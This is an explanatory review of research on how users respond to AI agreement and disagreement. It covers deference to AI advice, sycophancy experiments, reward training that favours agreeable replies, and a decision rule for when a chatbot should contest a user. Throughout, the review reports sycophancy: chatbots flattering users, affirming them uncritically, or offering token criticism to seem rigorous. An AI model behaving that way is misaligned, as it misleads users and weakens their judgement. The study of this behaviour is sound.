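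Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI was less persuasive when people were told it was an AI than when they were told it was a person. Their 554 participants were sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a related conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory, introduced either as an AI or as a person (a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training). Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one, although the researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label.

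People who thought they were talking to an AI felt a slightly greater threat to their freedom (d = 0.26) and self-image (d = 0.24), and they saw the AI as less neutral (d = 0.52). They did not argue back significantly more. Only perceived neutrality statistically accounted for the AI being less persuasive, so the added threat does not seem to explain the difference.

The human partners in this experiment had fairly modest standing, which would fit the idea that equals persuade better. But the experiment included no human expert for comparison, and the researchers suggest the health topic and growing wariness of chatbots as possible explanations. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was really human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label.

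A study comparing three labels for the same AI comes closer to separating the effect of status from the effect of being human. *Artificial Influence* is a preregistered study of 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, they talked with ChatGPT for five minutes or five rounds, believing it was a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT, and became less certain of their belief under all three labels. Boissin and colleagues cite a version of this work as finding that the human-expert label persuaded more. If so, higher standing helped to change the belief.

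Whether someone asked for an objection may matter as much as who made it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared requested and unrequested help. Unrequested help threatened people's self-image more, whether it came from a human or an AI, and people were less willing to accept it. Requested help was more threatening from an AI than from a human. Chatbots often object without being asked, although a user who asks one to check an argument has invited objections.

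AI also does not have higher standing everywhere. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. *Label Over Logic* (2026) found that readers trusted comments more when they were labeled as human-written than when they were labeled as AI-written. Lower trust does not necessarily mean less influence, though. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were no less persuasive when attributed to an "expert AI model".

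### Following AI when it is wrong

Yielding to a better-informed partner usually improves an answer, so the clearest sign of uncritical deference is following bad advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, using moral dilemmas. Their 165 participants answered alone, after hearing a group of actors on a video call, or after hearing a supposed AI that gave its answers either without justification or with a sentence or two of it. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the group or the AI chose an option that most people reject.

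Participants answered aloud and then in writing. The AI that gave reasons swayed them about as much as the human group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that conformity to an AI seems to work differently from conformity to a group. Since the AI swayed people more when it gave reasons, its standing alone cannot explain its influence, but the difference does not show that people thought the reasons through.

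Experts sometimes defer to AI too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as a human's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the proper mark if the score was labelled as an AI's, largely because the teachers credited the AI with more ability and responsibility. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

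People don't follow advice blindly, however. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made a visual judgement and then saw advice from a person or an algorithm. They reversed their choice in 29.5% of cases where the advice contradicted them, and did so more often when their first choice was wrong. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that wrong AI advice often lowered diagnostic accuracy, but that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow it, so the people who most need help are also the most likely to be misled.

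### Whether deferring is reasonable

Psychologists in this tradition tend to treat yielding as a failure to think. Philosophers have asked whether it might be the right response. The argument that it is, and that it still leaves something out, runs as follows:

1. When someone disagrees with you, your confidence should reflect how likely each of you was to be right in a disagreement of this kind.
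2. If the other party is much more reliable on the question, you are probably the one who is wrong, so you should adopt their answer.
3. Adopting an answer on authority does not by itself give you the reasons for it.
4. Understanding requires a grasp of those reasons, enough to explain the answer and to handle new cases.
5. You can therefore respond to a disagreement reasonably and still not understand the subject.

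Adam Elga defended a version of the first premise in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On this view, when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before working through the question, had you supposed that the two of you would disagree in this way. In an example David Christensen published the same year, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become about equally confident in the two answers. Critics reply that a friend who calculated correctly has better evidence and need not lower their confidence so much.

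The second premise follows from the first if the partner's reliability is known and the two parties' mistakes are independent. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a partner on a proportion p. When they disagree, the probability that the user is right is

0.6 × (1 − p) / [0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p]

Suppose a user who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagrees with a partner whose errors are independent of the user's. The user has a 50% chance of being right if the partner is a peer who is also right 60% of the time, but only a 14% chance if the partner is an AI that is right 90% of the time. The user should then usually accept the AI's answer. This reasoning does not apply to a contrarian AI, whose objections carry no information, or to questions on which the AI's record is poor or unknown.

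Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by following an authority than by working alone, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons, not just add to them. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who sets aside all their own reasons can no longer notice when an authority says something absurd. This objection seems especially strong for chatbots. If a chatbot insisted that a half plus a third is two fifths, the student's best protection would be noticing that two fifths is less than a half.

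Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can be an authority in this sense. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argued in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accurate predictions don't make an AI system an expert, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. Even if this is true, a user can have good reason to rely on an accurate system, as she would on a calculator.

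The last three premises are harder to dispute, but they don't imply that deference prevents understanding. A student can accept five sixths because the chatbot is probably right and then ask why. But she has less incentive to ask than she would after disagreeing with a peer. Suppose that working through the problem would settle it for certain. After a disagreement with the peer in the example, her best guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the work would raise that chance by 50 percentage points. After a disagreement with the AI, its answer is already 86% likely to be right, so the work would add only 14 points. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it would add about 1.5 points.

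This is a rational counterpart to the conflict of incompetencies that doesn't involve wounded pride. But it includes only the value of getting today's answer right. If the student has to add fractions in an exam next week without the chatbot, working through the problem is just as useful no matter who raised the objection.

### The effect on each outcome

| Outcome | What the partner's higher standing does to the benefit | Strength of the evidence |
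|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leaves it, and may increase it, when the partner is right | Fairly strong for single beliefs |
| Calibration | Probably reduces it when people judge by status and not by the partner's record | Weak |
| Durability | Leaves at least some of it for conspiracy beliefs | Moderate, without a comparison to peers |
| Unaided performance | Reduces it when people feel inferior or in competition, but doesn't remove it | Suggestive, from short tasks with human partners |

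A partner of high standing can also talk people out of a correct answer. The medical review is slightly reassuring about calibration. In most of the studies that measured confidence, wrong AI advice made users less confident in their decisions, so they may have sensed a problem even when they followed the advice.

The older experiments with children suggest that copied answers fade, yet people who knowingly talked with an AI still doubted their conspiracy theory two months later. The findings are compatible if those people took in the evidence rather than only deferring to the AI. They might also have found it easy to remember which side won the argument.

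The closest evidence on unaided performance comes from the novice-and-expert version of the number task, but its experts were human. The experiments that varied the AI and human labels measured belief in the claim under discussion and did not give people new problems to solve alone. A direct test would have a supposed peer, a human expert and an AI raise the same objections, with and without a comparison of ability, and then give people new problems weeks later.

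## What weeks of agreement or challenge do to users

A chatbot may agree or disagree with a daily user hundreds of times, often about her own life. Experiments on single conversations show which effects might build up over weeks.

### One conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States considered personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged this person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read one reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed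 it over eight rounds with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received affirmation and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
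|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed either rating.

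These gaps don't show how much affirmation raised people's conviction and how much disapproval lowered it, because no group gave its ratings without advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. One sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. The two studies used different questions, but this result suggests that disapproval may have produced much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. It is also unclear whether people with real conflicts became more accurate when they felt less in the right, since nobody had judged who was at fault.

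*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people and includes a control group, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate their view of gun control, another's was told to question it, and a third's had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

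The effects on attitudes and certainty were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a validating conversation and 2.28 points less extreme after a challenging one, compared with the control group. Certainty rose by 4.04 points after validation and fell after challenge. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

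The third experiment separated facts from validation. A validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than a challenging one when both supplied facts, but their effects on extremity did not differ when neither did. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI's counterarguments lost most of their effect when it could not use evidence.

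These findings come from chatbots instructed to agree or object, and everyday chatbots may not have the same effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's broader experiment, an ordinary and measurably sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from theirs than other participants did (p = .02). Frequent users therefore showed no sign of being easier to entrench, although people who choose to use AI often may differ from others in many ways.

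### Three weeks with an AI that agrees, stays neutral or objects

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o. A fourth group had no AI conversations and only answered surveys at the beginning and end.

The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, a second pass through a language model removed affirming language from each reply. The challenging version had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and style.

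In each session, participants picked one of 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers wrote these so that the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, and uncritical support could do harm. Each conversation lasted at least seven turns, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones.

The main statistical tests compared the other groups with the sycophantic one. The table gives the results from the main article, and d is the difference in standard deviations.

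| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Sycophantic compared with challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher | Higher |
| Finding the conversation helpful, feeling better after it, intending to follow the advice | Higher | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference | Higher |
| Emotional well-being | No difference | No difference |
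| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) | No result given |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) | No result given |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) | No result given |

Advice from the sycophantic version was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user than advice from the neutral and challenging versions.

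The clearest result about thinking for the challenging AI is that people it questioned were less certain of their perspectives after a session than people whose sycophantic AI agreed with them. The objections plausibly lowered certainty, since the neutral group did not differ significantly from the sycophantic group, but the article does not directly compare the challenging and neutral groups.

The effect of agreement on certainty did not visibly accumulate either. Over the three weeks, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and feeling understood was the only measure taken after each session that rose. Repeated agreement about a single dilemma might still make people surer, but this design could not show that because the sessions covered a dozen different dilemmas.

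Intellectual humility is a readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong. The sycophantic group's humility was almost identical to the neutral group's, so there was no evidence that three weeks of agreement reduced it. The main article does not settle whether three weeks of objections increased it.

The study measured how participants rated their own certainty and humility, not how well they reasoned. They solved no problems and judged no claims, and most of their dilemmas had no correct answer. Someone can become less certain without getting any better at telling good arguments from bad ones. For the same reason, the results can't show whether participants became better calibrated, since lower certainty is an improvement only for people who were too certain before.

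### How objections can disappear

About 16% of participants with an AI dropped out of the three-week study, with no significant difference between the three versions. Participants could not change their AI and earned a bonus for finishing, whereas ordinary users can leave a chatbot that annoys them.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants to have three short exchanges with each version, without labels and in random order, and then pick the one they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

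The test statistic in the article implies that the two less popular versions, including the challenging AI, received 125 and 102 votes. It doesn't show which version received which total, but at least a fifth of participants must have chosen the challenging one.

Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues consistently preferred and chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. They considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Users who make this mistake may leave a challenging chatbot for a sycophantic one because they think the sycophantic one is more neutral.

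Even a small preference for agreeable chatbots can matter over time. Suppose 100 people start with a challenging chatbot and, each week, one in ten of those still using it switches to an agreeable one. After 12 weeks, only about 28 would be left. Comparing them with those who switched would confuse the effect of the chatbot's objections with the effect of whatever made these people stay.

### Ratings of accurate and agreeable assistants

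People often rate an assistant without knowing how accurate it is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. It was also told to remain respectful and not disagree for its own sake. Of the other three versions, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions.

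All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions without pressure. The researchers then had them answer questions from a truthfulness test while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. The versions differed greatly under this pressure, as the table shows.

In a separate study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The last three columns give the percentage of discussions after which the person changed their opinion, moved away from the neutral midpoint, or became less confident.

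| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the version without special instructions.

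These participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a different task and the policy questions had no correct answers that could have shown the objective version's advantage. The instructions also changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

The confidence result points the same way as the three-week study. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times higher with the objective version than with the uninstructed one. This result is weaker than it looks, because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests (p = .056). How often people changed their opinion hardly varied between versions.

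A third study by Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions, and revise the drafts themselves. People added about 15 words on average with the objective version, compared with 7 with the mildly sycophantic one. The more critical feedback led to more work but no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, even while the AI was there to help.

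In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted an opposing chatbot less than other chatbots but shifted their opinions more after talking to it. User ratings are thus a poor measure of how a conversation affected someone's thinking. The study also found that after talking to a chatbot that reinforced their views, people expressed more agreement with the next person they talked to online.

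### From ratings to training

Ratings matter beyond the person who gives them, because developers use them in training. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly as follows:

1. People compare or rate a model's replies.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will rate highly.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces more of the replies for which the reward model predicts high ratings.

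If people rate replies higher for agreeing with them, a model trained to predict those ratings will also rate agreement higher, whether or not the answer is better. Batista and Griffiths attribute chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on such predicted ratings. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that people can prefer responses that agree with them even when those responses are no more truthful.

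In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments where all replies came openly from an AI, participants were also about 13% more likely to say they would return to the affirming AI for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments support the claim that users prefer affirming replies, but they did not test the effect of training a model on those ratings.

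Developers may also increase agreement while aiming at something else, such as warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher compared original models with versions trained to sound warmer, using questions that did or did not include a user's wrong belief.

There is evidence against chatbots growing steadily more sycophantic, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one. User approval seems to discourage developers from making chatbots much more challenging, but gives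 them little reason to make chatbots even more agreeable.

### Agreement that grows with memory

A chatbot may also object less as it accumulates information about a user, without new training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 people each sent GPT-4.1 Mini about 90 queries in one continuous conversation over two weeks. The researchers then used each person's history to generate new answers from several models.

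Giving models a profile of the user made them more likely to flatter the user or agree excessively when asked for personal advice. The effect varied by model, and this kind of sycophancy rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Political explanations moved closer to the user's views only when the model could accurately infer those views.

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat after every session, so the challenging AI had no history that could make it more agreeable. In ordinary use, a chatbot that objected in the first week might object less in the third, and the user might take this as a sign that her ideas had improved.

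### Reasoning alone after weeks of use

The four-week news study by Rani and colleagues comes closest to showing what repeated disagreement does to later reasoning. Participants became less accurate on new items, mainly because they got worse at spotting fake ones. The chatbot searched the web for evidence and presented it in up to nine rounds of conversation, so participants could correct their verdicts without learning to find evidence themselves. Rani and colleagues suggest that tailored facts, stated confidently, may persuade well for the same reason that they encourage reliance.

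The study cannot show whether disagreement caused the decline. Every participant used the same chatbot, which disagreed with wrong verdicts and agreed with right ones. Comparing participants who received many objections with those who received few would not settle the question, because those who received more had made more mistakes.

Trattner reviews other evidence on what people can do alone after using AI. In a study of several colonoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes might explain the drop, and spotting a growth is a different skill from weighing an argument. In a randomised programming experiment, people with access to AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well, which is different from losing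 a skill they already had.

How an AI helps also matters. In the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered later exam scores, but a tutoring version that guided pupils largely avoided the harm. An AI that disagrees with users might work like the tutor if it makes them look for their own mistakes, or like the unrestricted version if it finds the mistakes for them.

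Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the AI disagreed for three weeks but did not measure reasoning. Rani and colleagues measured unaided performance for four weeks without varying the AI's disagreement.

### Three conjectures about repeated objections

Meeting objections week after week could affect people in several ways. The effects below are conjectures, and more than one could occur in the same person.

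People might grow used to objections. The student who adds fractions might stop reading past "this isn't quite right", much as people stop noticing an alarm that goes off every day. Ignoring objections is sensible if most are mistaken, but it becomes harmful when she also ignores good ones.

People might learn to anticipate the AI's objections and check for those flaws before they ask. Or they might rely on the AI to find flaws and stop checking their own work.

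The existing results are not enough to choose between these explanations. In the study by Rani and colleagues, accuracy may have fallen because participants handed over the search, or because they were tired or bored. Several explanations also fit the flat or slightly falling certainty in the three-week study. A single conversation can lower belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months, but that doesn't show a change in how people check later beliefs.

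### An experiment to tell them apart

A suitable experiment would vary the AI's objections while keeping the problems and the available facts the same. It could run as follows:

1. Participants work through problems with known answers several times a week for six weeks, for example judging whether short arguments support their conclusions. They state an answer, a reason and a level of confidence each time.
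2. The researchers randomly assign them to four groups. One AI objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, one objects to every answer, and one agrees with every answer. The fourth group works without AI.
3. At the end of each session, everyone sees the correct answers with the same explanations. A group that does better later then cannot owe it to having received more facts.
4. In the first and last weeks, everyone, including the group without AI, also reads a set of prepared objections, half of them sound and half unsound. The sets are equally difficult.
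5. On a few randomly chosen problems, participants write down the strongest reason their answer might be wrong before they see any reply. Asking every time would itself train them to look for flaws.
6. On some problems, participants learn beforehand that an AI will check their answer, and on others that it will not.
7. Everyone solves new problems alone before the six weeks, straight after them and a month later.

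The later test is necessary because benefits of discussion between pupils have sometimes appeared only after a delay. It would also meet Trattner's three requirements for measuring unaided performance.

| Conjecture | What the results would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Growing used to objections | Sound objections correct fewer wrong answers in the last week than in the first, and less so in the groups that met few or no objections |
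| Learning to anticipate objections | People find more flaws in their answers before any reply, and solve more new problems alone a month later |
| Handing the search for flaws to the AI | People find fewer flaws when they expect a check; if the habit has spread, they also find fewer when they know there will be none |

The prepared objections would show whether people's resistance is useful or harmful. If only the unsound objections lose their effect, people have learned to judge objections, but if the sound ones lose theirs too, people have stopped listening. The announcement about checking would show whether someone saves effort only when she expects help or no longer checks even when she is alone.

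Unaided scores alone could hide large effects on users. Some people might learn to anticipate objections while others stop checking, and the average would show no change if the two effects cancelled out.

The experiment would have to be large because several effects in the three-week study were about a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each. If 16% dropped out, as in the AI groups of that study, researchers would have to recruit nearly 1,900 people for the four groups.

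## When and how a model should contest a user's view

A chatbot that objects to a user's view may correct a mistake, or it may talk her out of a correct answer. Either way, the objection takes up her time and may annoy her. A simple rule for weighing these effects can illustrate what a model would have to estimate before objecting, although nobody can measure the rule's terms precisely during a conversation.

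### A decision rule

A model should contest a user's view when

P(wrong) × P(corrected) × gain > P(right) × P(misled) × loss + friction

P(wrong) is the chance that the user is wrong, and P(corrected) is the chance that, if she is wrong, she corrects herself after the objection. P(right) is the chance that she is right, and P(misled) is the chance that, if she is right, the objection moves her to a wrong view. Friction covers downsides that arise whether or not she changes her mind, such as lost time and irritation.

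Suppose an objection has a 50% chance of changing a user's mind, whether she is right or wrong. Correcting a mistake gains 10 points, causing one loses 10, and the friction from objecting loses 1. If there is a 70% chance that she is wrong, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 2.5, so the model should contest her view. If the chance is 55%, the expected gain is 2.75 and the expected loss is 3.25, so the model should not contest it, even though she is more likely to be wrong than right. The expected gain and loss are equal at 60%.

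At 55%, the model could still ask a question, or show her some evidence and let her draw the conclusion. Suppose a question moves only 20% of users who are wrong and 10% of those who are right, and causes half as much friction as an objection. The expected benefit is then 1.1 points and the expected harm is 0.95, so asking is just worthwhile. At 70%, a question has a net benefit of 0.6 points and an objection has 1 point, so the objection is better. These thresholds would change with other figures, but a weaker intervention generally suits a less certain model because it does less damage when the model is mistaken.

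Whether objecting helps depends on the model's calibration. If a model estimates a 70% chance that users are wrong in cases where they are wrong only half the time, the expected benefit of objecting is actually 2.5 and the expected harm is 3.5, so its objections do harm on average.

### Reasons the user can check

The example assumes that objections move people who are right as easily as people who are wrong. This is roughly what happens when users can't check the AI's claims. For instance, when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allowed an AI to lie about conspiracy theories, it was persuasive whether it argued for or against them.

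The results are very different when people can follow the argument themselves. In the first puzzle experiment by Trouche and colleagues, arguments for the right answer changed the minds of 18 of 40 students who were wrong, while arguments for the wrong answer changed none of the 35 who were right. With those rates and the same gain, loss and friction, objecting would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the user was wrong exceeded about 22%, compared with 60% in the example. An overconfident model would also do less harm, because users who were right would keep their answers.

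Short logic puzzles are unusually easy to check, so 22% is close to a best case. The user also has to be able to do the checking. A link to a technical paper is little or no help to someone who can't read it or doesn't open it. The student adding fractions can check that two fifths is less than a half, so that is a better reason to give than that most textbooks disagree.

### Facts, values, decisions and exercises

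A user who plans to take antibiotics for flu is making a factual error with real consequences, because antibiotics don't work against viruses. If the model is 98% sure that she is wrong, the sides are 4.9 and 1.1 even at the less favourable rates of the first example, so it should tell her plainly. If she gives the wrong release year for a film while asking about something else, the gain and loss might be only 1 point each, and the sides would be 0.49 and 1.01. The model could still correct the year in a few words, which would cause less friction than a full objection. But the correction has to be clear, since readers can miss pushback surrounded by praise.

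The rule can't be applied to a contested value question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, because people disagree about what it would mean for the user to be wrong, so nobody can give the first term a value. The model could still sway her. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, people moved towards an AI's opinions even though the researchers had chosen its side without regard to merit. The model can still contest the factual parts of her argument. If she says that no country permits euthanasia, she is mistaken whatever she thinks of the practice. The model can also point out where two of her views conflict and let her decide which to give up.

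Personal decisions mix facts and values, and the user usually knows far more about her situation than the model does. Suppose she wants to leave her job to start a business and calculates that her savings will last eight months. If she forgot to include tax, the model can be nearly sure she made an error and should point it out. Whether she should take the risk depends on how much she dislikes her job, how her family would cope and other things the model may not know.

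Even when the stakes are high, a model that has heard only one side of the story would do better to ask about what is missing and contest only the parts of the plan it can assess. If the gain and loss were 100 points each and friction still took away 1 point, the model should object whenever the chance of error exceeded 51%. But it can't tell 51% from 45% when it has heard only one side.

A learning exercise is meant to improve a student's later unaided performance, so correcting her answer today may help very little. The chatbot could instead ask whether two fifths is more or less than a half, so that she has to find the conflict herself. The closest evidence for this approach comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tutoring version of GPT-4 largely avoided the harm that unrestricted access did to later exam scores.

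In an exercise, asking "How do you know?" can be worthwhile even when the student is almost certainly right. She may have guessed or copied a correct answer such as five sixths, and explaining it would show whether she understands it. When someone only wants a quick answer, questioning a view that is almost certainly right is seldom worthwhile.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent in human groups led to more and better solutions than devil's advocacy. The decision rule suggests a similar preference for AI, but for a reason unrelated to sincerity. A model that assesses the evidence can limit its objections to cases where the user is probably wrong. A contrarian AI objects whatever the evidence, so the chance that the user is wrong when it objects is the share of all her views that are wrong. If that share is 40%, the two sides of the rule in the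 first example are 2 and 4, and the contrarian AI does harm on average.

Telling an AI to disagree is more promising when people are unusually likely to be wrong, or when they can test its arguments. It also helps if they know the AI was told to disagree, because they can then consider its arguments without treating the disagreement itself as evidence that they are wrong.

Some designers let the conversation determine which side the AI takes. *Your Thoughtful Opponent* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that joins two people in a spoken game about ethical dilemmas, such as whether to allow killer robots. Each player first gives a position and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. If the players agree, the AI takes the opposite position, and if they disagree, it supports the less confident player. The strength of the AI's position starts at the players' average confidence. Persuasive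 arguments can weaken it, so the AI can change sides, which a human devil's advocate normally may not do.

There is little evidence so far that this works. Four people with computer science backgrounds tried a prototype with one human player. They rated its competence as about equal to their own, which is encouraging for anyone who wants people to treat an AI as a peer. One found its sudden change of opinion disruptive, and two thought some of its replies lacked support. Kim and colleagues did not measure learning.

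An AI might also object in order to please the user. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that newer models flatter people who dislike open praise by offering mild criticism they can easily rebut, which leaves them feeling like people who welcome rigorous debate. His evidence is anecdotal. After he moved one step of an argument as a model had suggested, a fresh copy of the same model sometimes recommended the original order.

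A simpler explanation is that the order didn't matter and a model asked for suggestions will usually produce one. Even so, a developer who counts objections would credit such a model with disagreeing. A better test would be to plant a serious flaw in a draft and see whether the model mentions it or objects to something trivial instead.

### An AI peer that keeps pushing back

*Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted constructive controversy, the Johnsons' classroom method, for 144 undergraduates working with GPT-4. Each student chose a side on a question such as whether good intentions excuse bad outcomes. The AI took the other side, but the two had to work together on three arguments for the student's position, as if preparing for a debate.

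Every student did this with two versions of the AI. The first had only an opposing view and a shared goal, and it usually stopped objecting when a student told it to get on with the task. In the second, another language model monitored the conversation. It prompted the AI to press its disagreement when much of an issue was still unexplored, and to look for common ground when the student and the AI were about to repeat themselves. This version sometimes would not start on a new argument until the student had dealt with its objections to the current one.

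Students exchanged more messages with the persistent version, but they did not write better arguments. Tanprasert and colleagues divided them into 77 "efficiency-driven" learners, who mostly wanted help with the task, and 67 "curiosity-driven" learners, who liked being challenged. The efficiency-driven students produced a less varied set of arguments with the persistent version, felt less in control and were less emotionally engaged. Of the curiosity-driven students, 56 preferred the persistent version, though their arguments were no better with it.

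That preference is partly built into the definitions of the two groups, because the researchers sorted students by how they behaved in the conversations and what they wrote about them afterwards. Some students also complained that the persistent AI wandered off the subject or made them spend more time explaining themselves, which under the decision rule is friction without any visible gain.

The experiment can't show whether disagreement helps, because both versions disagreed with the student and nobody worked alone or with an AI that agreed. The versions also differed in more than persistence. When GPT-5 later rated the conversations, the persistent version scored higher on skilled disagreement but lower on rationality and on pursuing the shared goal. Each student worked with each version only once, usually for about 20 minutes, and Tanprasert and colleagues scored arguments prepared with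 the AI's help. Students may have learned something from the longer exchange that would appear only when they later wrote an argument alone.

Half the students had read a description of how each version would behave. Reading it made no difference overall, but efficiency-driven students who had read it wrote weaker arguments, mainly because they dealt less with possible rebuttals. The researchers suggest that these students had accepted that the AI was supposed to object and so felt less need to answer it. If so, telling users that an AI is playing devil's advocate could make its objections easier to ignore.

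### AI facilitators in groups

In the most encouraging trial of AI dissent, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers discussed by text which of three candidates to hire. Each candidate had ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" attributes. Each member saw only six attributes per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. These partial lists pointed each member to a different candidate, so the group had to share private information to find the best one.

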